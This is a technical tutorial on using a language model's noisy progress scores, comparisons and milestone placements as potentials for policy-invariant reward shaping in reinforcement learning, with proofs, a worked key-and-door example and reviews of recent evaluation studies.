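# Turning a language model's noisy state assessments into potential-based shaping rewards

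## Potential-based shaping and why a random scorer complicates it

Potential-based reward shaping is a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer gives each state a potential, a number that represents how promising the state is. The agent receives a small extra reward for moving to a state of higher potential and a small penalty for moving to a lower one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra rewards of this form do not change which behaviour is best. Designers have usually written the potential by hand or extracted it from demonstrations. Since about 2024, several groups have taken it from a large language model, which can read a description of a state and estimate how close it is to the goal. However, the theorem concerns a fixed function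 from states to numbers, and a language model may score the same state differently each time.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what comes next. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

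Following a policy produces a trajectory of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The trajectory's discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends and the reward stays constant. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and there may be more than one.

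Many tasks give a reward only on success. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robot arms to open doors and press buttons, with a reward of 1 in the goal position and 0 elsewhere. With such a sparse reward, all failed trajectories have the same return, so the agent cannot tell a near miss from aimless movement until it reaches the goal by chance. In many of their runs without shaping, the agent never reached it, and the return stayed at zero throughout training.

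Reward shaping adds rewards to fill the gap, but if done carelessly, it changes the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts a 1998 case in which a bicycle-riding agent earned extra reward for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting that reward endlessly without reaching the goal. Grześ traces such failures to bonuses that reward an agent for entering a region but don't penalize it for leaving, so the agent gains by returning repeatedly.

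### The theorem and its proof

Potential-based shaping adds a term to the task's reward using a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's own reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Ng and colleagues proved that this addition does not change the set of optimal policies, a property known as policy invariance. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other transformation of the reward except positive linear rescaling may make a suboptimal policy optimal under the new reward.

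The proof of invariance needs only a few lines of algebra. Take a trajectory that stops after n steps, write U for its original return and U′ for its return with shaping, and let every sum run from t = 0 to t = n − 1. By definition,

U′ = Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].

Splitting the bracket into its three parts gives

U′ = Σ γᵗrₜ + Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ).

The first sum is U. Written out, the second sum is

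γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) + γⁿΦ(sₙ),

and the third, which carries the minus sign, is

Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁).

Every term from γΦ(s₁) to γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) stands in both and cancels. This cancelling is called telescoping, and it leaves only the two ends:

U′ = U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the last state has potential zero, then

U′ = U − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This argument applies to any state, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

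In a task that never ends, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. In a task that ends, the term remains unless the designer removes it, and Grześ gives an example of the harm this can do. From a state with potential 0, an agent can step to either of two terminal states. One has reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other has reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are therefore 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent prefers the terminal state with reward 0. Setting the potential of terminal states to zero fixes this. Grześ says the potential should also be zero wherever else a trajectory stops, including at a time limit, though this rule needs some care in practice.

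The proof uses three conditions on Φ, none of which requires it to be accurate: it is a function of the state, it is bounded, and it is zero at true terminal states. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, conclude that a language model's scores can be arbitrarily wrong at individual states without changing the optimal policies. They tested four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the reward, on a three-state task with γ = 0.9, and the same policy was best each time. One of their results also illustrates the condition on terminal states. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best return falls from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas the formula U − Φ(s₀) gives −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is γ² × 1, which is what remains if the terminal state keeps its potential of 1. The optimal policy stayed the same in this small task, but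 Grześ's example shows that a nonzero terminal potential can change it.

### What a bad potential can still do

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can affect how quickly an agent finds that policy. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the return that follows from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose Q-values start out higher by Φ(s). A potential is therefore a first guess at how much each state is worth. Experience will eventually correct a bad guess, but starting values that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the size of the task.

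Even a perfect potential can fail to help an agent learn. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal value of every state as the potential for an agent on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. For algorithms that adjust a policy directly instead of keeping Q-values, *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier.

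There is less evidence on wrong potentials. In their 2026 paper, Müller and Kudenko replaced the language model with an artificial labeller of known accuracy on a door-opening task and repeated each setting 20 times. Labels that were right at least 60 percent of the time sped up learning. When most labels were wrong, the agent tended to do worse than an unshaped agent early in training, but it still learned to maximise the true reward, even when every label was wrong. In the same passage, they also report that all the shaped runs outperformed the unshaped one, which is hard to reconcile with an early deficit. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the theorem than for how much wrong labels delay learning.

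### How a language model differs from a potential function

Language models are accurate enough to be useful as a source of rough potentials. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, tested seven open models on text-based household and science tasks. On average, the models were right 92.5 percent of the time when asked which of two situations was further along, and 74.7 percent when asked to place one situation on a list of milestones. However, the household comparisons left out near-ties, which matter for shaping because a shaping term compares consecutive states. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, asked models to rank consecutive states in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. GPT-4 ranked 98 percent of the pairs correctly, but the much smaller Llama-3 8B ranked only 54 percent correctly, barely better than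 chance.

Such mistakes only slow learning as long as the model gives a state the same score every time, but its answers can vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same comparisons 50 times each and found that, on average, 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority. The rate was 4 to 6 percent for the typical question, but it exceeded 20 percent for more than a quarter of the questions and reached 56 percent for one. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls random variation in a model's output, to zero reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. The models compared written answers of deliberately similar quality, not game states, but neighbouring states are also close in quality. This variation breaks the proof unless it is dealt with, because γΦ(s₁) cancels only when both transitions that touch s₁ use the same number, and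 a new query at each visit would supply two different ones.

Some answers contain no usable number. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), fewer than 3 percent of answers from each of the seven judge models lacked a valid score from 1 to 10. In those cases, the models replied in words, gave a range, went outside the scale or ran out of space before giving a score. *SLMJury* (2026) found that strong models' scores parse cleanly and that most failures come from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Refusals can be far more common. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 14 vision-language models a demonstration of a robot task and one picture from partway through, then asked for the percentage completed. One model, Intern3.5-VL-38B, answered "not applicable" in 38 percent of the cases that did have an answer. The theorem holds for any bounded values, but every state must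 have one, so a program needs a rule for missing scores.

Bias is harder to notice than a blank answer because biased answers look normal. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 72 percent of the questions. In Müller and Kudenko's robot-arm tasks, Ovis2 preferred the second image at least 80 percent of the time, even though they showed it every pair in both orders. Numerical scores can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that most models' progress estimates cluster at 0 or 100 percent, near 50 percent, or at a few recurring values in between. A potential built from such scores is flat over long stretches of the task, where the shaping term gives the agent no direction.

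An agent may take hundreds of thousands of steps, and Müller and Kudenko judged large models too expensive to query repeatedly during training. They instead chose the smallest models that still followed the answer format, which have 8 and 16 billion parameters and run on a single graphics processor. On slow hardware, even a model of that size is impractical to query at every step. Hounwanou and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter model locally to write short plans, and the median plan, only 37 tokens long, took 58 seconds. At that rate, 200,000 calls would take more than four months.

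Most systems convert answers to rewards in much the same order, and the conversion has to deal with all of these defects. The designer describes the state, in text or as an image, and asks the model for a score, a comparison with another state or a place on a list of milestones. A parser extracts the answer and handles failures. The designer then combines repeated answers into a single value per state and stores it, so that every later visit to the state uses the same value. If there are too many states to ask about, a small neural network trained on the answers replaces the model. The designer scales the values to suit the task's own reward and sets terminal states to zero, and the training program computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step. The project's budget for model calls limits all of these choices. Lin and colleagues use a compact version in which they sample pairs of consecutive states,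 have the language model rank each pair, train a scoring network on the rankings and train the agent on differences between the network's scores.

### A running example

A small example task has four states. In state A the agent has no key, in B it holds the key, in C the door is open, and G is the goal, where the episode ends. The agent can move forward, move back or stay. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9. A language model receives a description of each state before the goal and rates the agent's progress five times on a scale from 0 to 1.

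| State | Five answers | Mean | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no key | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, key held | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, door open | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| G, goal | none needed | – | 0 |

On the direct route the shaping terms are:

- A to B: 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26
- B to C: 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23
- C to G: 0.9 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.7

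On the last step, the agent receives the reward of 1 along with the shaping penalty of −0.7, for a net reward of 0.3. The discounted sum of the three shaping terms is 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.81 × (−0.7) = −0.1, which matches the −Φ(A) from the derivation. The route's original return is 0.81, so its shaped return is 0.71.

Suppose the agent instead fetches the key, loses it, fetches it again and then goes to the goal. Moving back from B to A gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.31, and the five shaping terms, 0.26, −0.31, 0.26, 0.23 and −0.7, again have a discounted sum of −0.1. This longer route has an original return of 0.656 and a shaped return of 0.556, so shaping does not change how far it falls below the direct route. An agent that walks to C and stays there forever also receives a discounted shaping total of −0.1, and no original reward.

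The model's means of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for states A, B and C measure how much of the task is done, not the states' values under the optimal policy, which are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Using them as potentials still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This would be true even if the model had the order backwards and gave A 0.7 and C 0.1, but the agent's early experience would be very different. Picking up the key would then give a shaping reward of −0.34 and dropping it again would give 0.23, so the shaping rewards would steer an agent that had never seen the goal away from the door.

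Using one of the five answers for each state instead of their mean could make the shaping term for picking up the key as low as 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07 or as high as 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.0 = 0.45.

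## Describing states and asking for scores, comparisons or milestones

In the running example, the potentials of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 came from a language model that read a description of each state and rated the agent's progress. The description limits which states the model can tell apart, and so which states can have different potentials. Depending on the question, the model answers with a number, an ordering of two states or a place on a list of milestones.

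### Text and images

A simulator usually stores a state as numbers, such as joint angles or the contents of grid cells, and someone has to write code for each environment to convert these into text. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, Lin and colleagues describe which way the pole leans, at what angle, and which way it is moving. Hounwanou and colleagues call the conversion code a captioner and assume that it always returns the same short text for the same state. If the caption varied, the model's answer could vary too, and the same state could have more than one potential.

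A caption can also leave out information the model needs. If the captions in the running example mentioned the key but not the door, the model could not tell B from C, whatever question it was asked. Layouts are especially hard to put into words. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) describe a 3-by-3 maze as three rows of objects and acknowledge that such descriptions get harder to write as environments grow.

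Müller and Kudenko showed the model rendered images of a robot arm instead of captions, so a person only had to write a short goal such as "Open a drawer." However, they removed coloured markers from some images in case these distracted the model, and reworded two goals to specify where the light switch was and which burner to turn on. A flat image from one fixed camera also loses information, which they note may make some comparisons impossible to get right.

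The camera's position can matter too. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models' progress scores matched the true order of moments within a task, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 83.9 when the demonstration and the picture came from the same camera, but only 50.7 when they came from different ones. GPT-5 reached 89.4 in both cases. A fixed camera avoids this problem but may not show the object that matters. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, and none signalled when the decisive view was missing. The designer therefore has to check that the image shows everything the goal depends on.

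### Grouping many states into one

An abstract state is a group of environment states that share one description and therefore one potential. State C in the running example, "door open", could cover hundreds of positions in the room beyond the door. Policy invariance still holds because each environment state belongs to exactly one group, so the potential is a function of the state. The program should recognise the goal from the environment's end-of-episode signal, since a vague description might put the goal in the same group as the states around it.

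Coarse groups save queries, but they give the agent no direction within a group. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to cross the room, and γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9 to suit the longer task. Both ends of each step have the same potential, so the shaping term is

γΦ(C) − Φ(C) = (γ − 1)Φ(C) = −0.01 × 0.7 = −0.007.

The agent receives −0.007 whether it walks towards the goal, away from it or into a wall. Over 20 steps, this adds up to −0.14, or about −0.13 with discounting. Zhao and colleagues describe the small penalty as a mild discouragement of steps that do not advance the task, but it applies equally to useful steps that do not reach the next group. The penalty also grows with the potential. It is only 0.001 for a step within A, so an agent that has not yet found the goal is penalised less for wandering near the start than for searching the last room.

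Smaller groups restore some of the guidance. If the designer splits C into a near half with potential 0.7 and a far half with potential 0.85, crossing the middle of the room earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.85 − 0.7 ≈ 0.14. However, the model then has to judge more states, which differ less from one another.

For longer tasks, Bhambri and colleagues asked a language model for a plan of subgoals, such as picking up a key, opening a door and reaching the goal. A state's potential is the number of subgoals that are true in it. Their household task has five subgoals, and their tasks based on Mario and Minecraft have four each. In the running example, this method would give A a potential of 0, B 1 and C 2. The method doesn't ask the model about individual states, so a state's potential cannot vary from visit to visit, but someone has to write code that detects each subgoal in the environment.

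For short tasks, they kept every environment state and basic movement, ignored randomness and asked the language model for a full sequence of moves. A state-action pair received a potential if it appeared in the plan. This gives the agent guidance at almost every step, but 2024 models could rarely produce such a plan. Without a program to check their moves, the models found a valid route in only two of the twelve model-maze combinations. Plans made of subgoals were easier to produce. Claude Haiku listed every subgoal in all three longer tasks when it wrote the plan in one go, but in the household task it reached fewer than half of them when it chose one step at a time with a program checking each choice.

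### Descriptions that include the agent's history

In a text-based game, the latest message may not show what the agent is carrying or which cupboards it has searched. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the context the model evaluates as everything visible to the agent so far, including earlier observations and actions. The potential is then a function of the history, so two visits to the same state can have different potentials.

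The shaping rewards still telescope in this case, because each history has one potential. The difficulty is that the learner must estimate a value that depends on the history as well as the state. If V(s) is the original value of state s, its shaped value after history h is V(s) − Φ(h).

Suppose the description of B records whether the agent has dropped the key before, and the model scores B at 0.4 on the first pickup but 0.3 after a drop. The best route from B has an original return of 0.9, so its shaped return is 0.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A Q-table with a single row for B cannot store these two values separately. If the learner also updates its values using its own estimate of the next state, it can favour the wrong action. An action that leads to state s′ with history h′ gains roughly γ times the amount by which Φ(h′) exceeds the average potential of s′, so it can look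 better than it is just because the model scores that history highly. To prevent this, the designer can give the value estimate the same history or remove the history from the description.

Zhao and colleagues gave their policy only the two most recent steps. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and keeps no value estimate, so it avoids this error, but a Q-learner given the same potential would not avoid it.

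History can also mislead the model, because time spent on a task usually correlates with progress. Liang and colleagues found that step-by-step scores tracked how long an attempt had run more closely than what it had achieved, so descriptions should leave out step counters. It also helps to state what is true now instead of listing past actions. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the demonstration as a list of actions instead of pictures, the match between its scores and the true order fell from 89.4 to 55.8. In one of their examples, the robot handles a pot lid in both the first and the fourth step, and only the actions in between show whether the pumpkin is still in the pot. With a caption such as "the agent holds the key and the door is locked", the model doesn't have to infer the current state from past actions.

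### Asking for a score

The simplest way to query the model is to ask for a number. Hounwanou and colleagues tell the model that it is a progress estimator, give it a subgoal and a caption of the current state, and ask how close the agent is to completing the subgoal. The model must reply with only a single number from 0 to 1, and the program clamps the reply to that range.

Because the model scores progress on only the current subgoal, the score drops whenever a new subgoal begins. Suppose the subgoals in the running example are getting the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. The model scores A at 0.2 for getting the key, and B at 1.0 for getting the key but only 0.2 for opening the door. For the move from A to B, Hounwanou and colleagues' algorithm uses the old subgoal at both ends, so the shaping term is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.7. The next term starts from B's score of 0.2 for the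 new subgoal, so the two values for B do not cancel, and 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.72 remains as a bonus for completing the subgoal. Their proof of policy invariance assumes that these values always cancel, but they do so only while the subgoal stays the same. Their pilot could not reveal the problem because they ran it with shaping switched off to save computing time.

Scoring B against the new subgoal in both terms would restore the cancellation, but the move from A to B would then earn 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, a small penalty for picking up the key. It is simpler to ask for a score on the whole task, where 0 means no progress and 1 means completion.

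Even with a clear scale, the numbers are rough. When Zhang and colleagues gave the demonstration in pictures, the average error was 18.9 percent for GPT-5 and 65.2 percent for Intern3.5-VL-14B, the worst of the 14 models. Errors the size of GPT-5's would seldom confuse A with C in the running example, but they could easily reverse the order of two states whose true progress differs by 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to work in two stages, first finding the most similar step of the demonstration and then judging whether the picture came before or after it. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's match with the true order from 41.5 to 71.7. But for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, error rose from 34.0 to 44.8 percent, and the model wrongly declared more than half of the answerable cases impossible to judge. A small model may follow the two-stage format without reasoning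 any better.

A model may also understand a scene better than its written numbers suggest. *TOPReward* (2026) argues that writing accurate progress numbers requires skill at following instructions and handling numerical values, and that a model can understand a video without these skills. It therefore estimates progress from the probabilities the model assigns to possible output tokens. This only works with models that expose those probabilities.

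### Asking which of two states is closer to the goal

A comparison query doesn't need a scale. Lin and colleagues use a prompt that describes the environment, the task and the ranking criteria, gives a worked example with reasoning, presents two consecutive states and ends with a question. For the cart-pole task, they ask whether the move from the first state to the second is a good transition, and the model answers yes or no. They state that "yes" ranks the first state higher, but in their worked example it means that the second state is better. Anyone reusing the prompt should follow the example, because the other reading would reverse every label.

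The ranking criterion needs as much care as the format. Lin and colleagues wanted a hopping robot to move forward without falling, and they asked the models to compare its speed in two states. They report that the weaker models' rankings then encouraged the robot to move faster instead of simply forward. The weaker models also ranked states less accurately on harder tasks. Llama-3 8B ranked 69 percent of pairs correctly in a grid world without doors, but it was barely better than chance when the agent needed a key.

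Müller and Kudenko prompt the model to describe what two images have in common, then how they differ with respect to the goal, and finally to answer 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better or −1 if there is no difference. For the kitchen tasks, they added instructions for resolving conflicts. The model should first compare the state of the target object and, if that is the same, how close the gripper is to it. If the gripper is not visible in either image, the model should answer that there is no difference.

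They tested the labels on 100 images per task, taken from successful runs. Pairing every image with every image, including itself, in both orders gave 10,000 comparisons. The two distances described in the kitchen prompt determined the correct answer. The accuracies in the table exclude "no difference" answers.

| Task | First image preferred | Second image preferred | No difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
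| Press button | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 0.594 |
| Open window | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 0.547 |
| Open drawer | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 0.477 |
| Open door | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 0.485 |
| Open microwave | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 0.753 |
| Turn on burner | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 0.702 |
| Flip light switch | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 0.604 |

The drawer and door labels were no more accurate than always choosing the same position, which would give an accuracy of 0.495. The counts show that Ovis2 strongly favoured the second image in the first four tasks, which come from the Meta-World benchmark. In the three kitchen tasks, Qwen3-VL was more accurate and chose between the two images much more evenly. Those tasks also used a more detailed prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the better model. Müller and Kudenko suggest that fewer "no difference" answers may indicate better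 labels from the same model, but the microwave task had more of these answers and higher accuracy than the burner task.

Order bias limits accuracy. When every pair appears in both orders, the second image is the right answer about half the time, so a model that chooses it in 93.6 percent of cases, as Ovis2 did in the window task, cannot be right more than about 56 percent of the time. Ovis2's accuracy of 54.7 percent was close to that limit. Judging from the counts, about 90 percent of its 639 choices of the first image were correct.

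The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and accept an answer only if it favours the same state each time. Suppose the model picks B over A in both orders. The designer accepts that answer. If the model then compares B and C and picks whichever state comes second, it favours C once and B once, so the designer can't tell from these answers which of the two is closer to the goal.

In the window task, this filter would keep at most 639 of the 4,950 distinct pairs, but roughly nine in ten of those labels would be correct. In the button task, it would keep at most 1,906 pairs, with about three quarters labeled correctly. In the drawer task, only about a third of Ovis2's choices of the first image were right, so the filter would not help. Asking in both orders removes the influence of position but does not correct errors that arise because the model cannot judge the states.

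*From Weights to Words* (2026) applies this filter to comparisons of options. It discards inconsistent answers and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which converts preferences into scores, to the rest. This is a drawback for shaping, because an inconsistent answer may mean that two states are equally far along. A designer can instead record the pair as a tie, which brings their potentials closer together. In training, Müller and Kudenko draw the two images at random and ask only once per pair. The model's preference for the second image then favors each state equally often, so it adds noise rather than a consistent bias toward one state.

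Lin and colleagues always show the earlier state first, so they cannot distinguish a bias towards "yes" from real progress. If an agent picks up and drops the key equally often, a biased model labels both moves as good, and the labels cancel. But a move that the agent cannot undo, such as breaking an object, appears in only one direction, so the model would label it as progress every time.

Designers also have to decide whether to allow ties. Zhao and colleagues' comparison prompt accepts only A or B, so the model must choose even between identical states. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only when two answers are indistinguishable, and it asks for a confidence rating.

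### Placing a state on a milestone ladder

Comparisons alone rank states but do not give them the numerical values a potential needs. If B is ahead of A and C is ahead of B, the potentials of A, B and C could be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A milestone ladder is an ordered list of accomplishments with values fixed in advance, so the model only has to identify how far up the list a state is.

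Zhao and colleagues build a ladder of milestones for each task from one successful demonstration. They give a pretrained model the task description and the full demonstration and ask for 4 to 10 intermediate milestones, with more for complex tasks. Each milestone has a name, a criterion and a value. The criteria must describe states, not steps of the demonstration, and the model must be able to verify them from what the agent can see. The values rise from 0 at the start to 1 at completion and should reflect how much progress each milestone represents, so the gaps need not be equal. In their example, seeing the target cup is worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40.

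They generate the ladder once and keep it fixed. To place a new situation, they show the model the task, the ladder and the agent's context, but not the demonstration. They ask which milestone best matches the progress so far and tell the model not to credit anything the agent has not yet achieved. The model reasons first and then names one milestone, whose value becomes the potential. For the running example, the ladder could have "not started" at 0, "holds the key" at 0.4, "door open" at 0.7 and "goal reached" at 1. The shaping program would still set the terminal state's potential to 0.

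The wording of a criterion can make the potential depend on past events as well as the current state. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the criterion is that the agent "has successfully picked up the target cup", which remains true after the agent drops it. If the criterion were "The agent is holding the cup", the potential would fall when the agent dropped it. Each milestone also creates an abstract state, so the agent gets no direction between milestones.

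The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the seven models tested. The household tasks come from the ALFWorld benchmark and the science tasks from ScienceWorld.

| Model | Household, comparison | Household, ladder | Science, comparison | Science, ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 92.7 | 58.0 | 97.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 60.0 | 81.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.3 | 80.7 | 96.7 | 76.0 |
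| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.3 | 82.0 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.3 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.7 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 70.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 15.3 |

Average accuracy was 92.5 percent for comparisons and 74.7 percent for placement, partly because a ladder has more possible answers than a comparison. Placement accuracy also counts all errors equally, although for shaping an error of one milestone usually does less harm than an error of four. Model choice matters more for placement than for comparisons. MiMo-VL-7B compared states about as well as models several times its size but was much worse at placing them on a ladder.

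To decide which answers were correct, Zhao and colleagues used information that the models did not see. In the household tasks, a planning program calculated L(x), the number of steps an expert would still need from situation x. With x₀ as the starting situation, progress is

P(x) = 1 − L(x)/L(x₀).

If a task needs 10 steps at the start and 4 now, progress is 0.6. Human judgment matched this ordering in all 100 pairs checked by hand. The science tasks used the environment's own score, which gives partial credit for completed subgoals.

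The household comparisons exclude pairs whose progress differs by 0.12 or less, and both environments exclude pairs with equal progress. One expert step changes progress by 1/L(x₀), which exceeds 0.12 only when the whole task takes eight steps or fewer. In longer household tasks, the test therefore contains no pairs that are one expert step apart. The science tasks have no such threshold, but their score changes only when the agent completes a subgoal that earns credit, so any two situations with different scores are at least one subgoal apart.

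The ladder labels have a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues looked up the progress score at the point in the demonstration where each milestone occurred. For a new situation, they count the highest milestone whose score it has reached as the correct answer, even if that milestone's written criterion isn't met. An agent that does things in a different order may have made enough progress for the third milestone without meeting its criterion, and a model that reads the criterion literally would then be marked wrong.

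### Evidence on numbers and comparisons

Most direct tests of numeric scores against comparisons involve judging written text. *MENLO* (2025) asked models to judge how natural responses sounded in 47 languages. Comparing two responses side by side matched people's preferences better than scoring each one separately, with gains of up to 18.0 percent. Adding scored examples to the prompt barely narrowed the gap. Comparison probably works better because the second response gives the model a reference point.

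A reference answer can also help with numeric scores. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open models rated answers from 1 to 5. Their ratings agreed with people's preferences 67.8 percent of the time without a reference answer and 73.6 percent with one. A milestone ladder gives the model a similar aid, although the experiment didn't test judgments of progress through a task.

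Müller and Kudenko describe a 2025 reinforcement learning study in which Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways of getting rewards from language models. When asked directly for a number, the models missed important distinctions in complex environments. Learning a reward from the models' preferences worked best. However, comparisons can still miss lost progress. Liang and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B, a model trained to compare a robot's situation before and after a change, and found that it detected fewer than half of the cases in which the robot lost something it had already achieved.

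None of these experiments tested all three kinds of question on the same model and the same states. The case for comparisons is therefore stronger for clearly different states than for consecutive states, which differ only slightly.

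## Combining repeated answers into one value per state

The designer can average a state's repeated scores to get one value. If the model compares states instead of scoring them, the designer counts how often it prefers each state and fits scores to the counts. Both methods reduce random variation, but neither corrects a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Averaging numeric scores

The mean is the simplest way to combine scores. If a model's answers for a state have standard deviation σ, the mean of n independent answers has a standard error of σ/√n. This is roughly how far the mean will fall from the value that endless repetition would give. In the running example, the five answers for B are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. Only two of them differ from the mean of 0.4, each by 0.1, so

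σ ≈ √((0.01 + 0.01)/4) ≈ 0.071 and σ/√5 ≈ 0.032.

B's potential is therefore 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.03. The shaping term for picking up the key is 0.26. Since the answers for A have the same spread as those for B, the term's standard error is √(0.9² + 1²) × 0.032 ≈ 0.04. With only one answer per state, it would be about 0.10. The spread in the example is realistic. Yagubyan measured a standard deviation of about 0.60 points when two models repeatedly scored the same text from 1 to 10, which is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

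Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. Five answers per state easily separate A from B, whose means are 0.3 apart. If two states' means were only 0.05 apart, the designer would need 16 answers for each to make the difference twice its standard error. Answers vary more for some states than for others, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) recommends querying more often about items whose scores vary most. A designer could ask about every state three times, then ask again about those whose answers differ.

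The median is less sensitive to stray answers than the mean. If the model misread the scale and gave B a 1.0 instead of the 0.5, the mean would rise to 0.5 but the median would stay at 0.4. However, the median can hide small differences. Answers of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 have the same median as 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, although their means are 0.36 and 0.44.

A third method uses the model's token probabilities and needs only one call. The designer multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the model rates progress from 1 to 9 and gives one state a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.3. The expected score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. If the probabilities of 3 and 5 were swapped, the expected score would be 3.8, but the most likely score would still be 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping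 only the most likely score as a major source of inconsistent scores. Single-digit scores are convenient for this method because a decimal such as 0.4 usually takes several tokens.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods on pairs of written answers with known human preferences. GPT-4o's expected scores identified the better answer 88.0 percent of the time, against 84.6 percent for the median and 84.0 percent for the most likely score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79.3, 73.6 and 72.2 percent. Ties explain much of the difference. Llama's most likely scores were tied for 35 percent of pairs, and its expected scores identified the better answer in 69 percent of those. In shaping, fewer ties mean fewer consecutive states with the same potential. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using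 the whole distribution usually works better than taking a single score, although the best score range varied between models and datasets.

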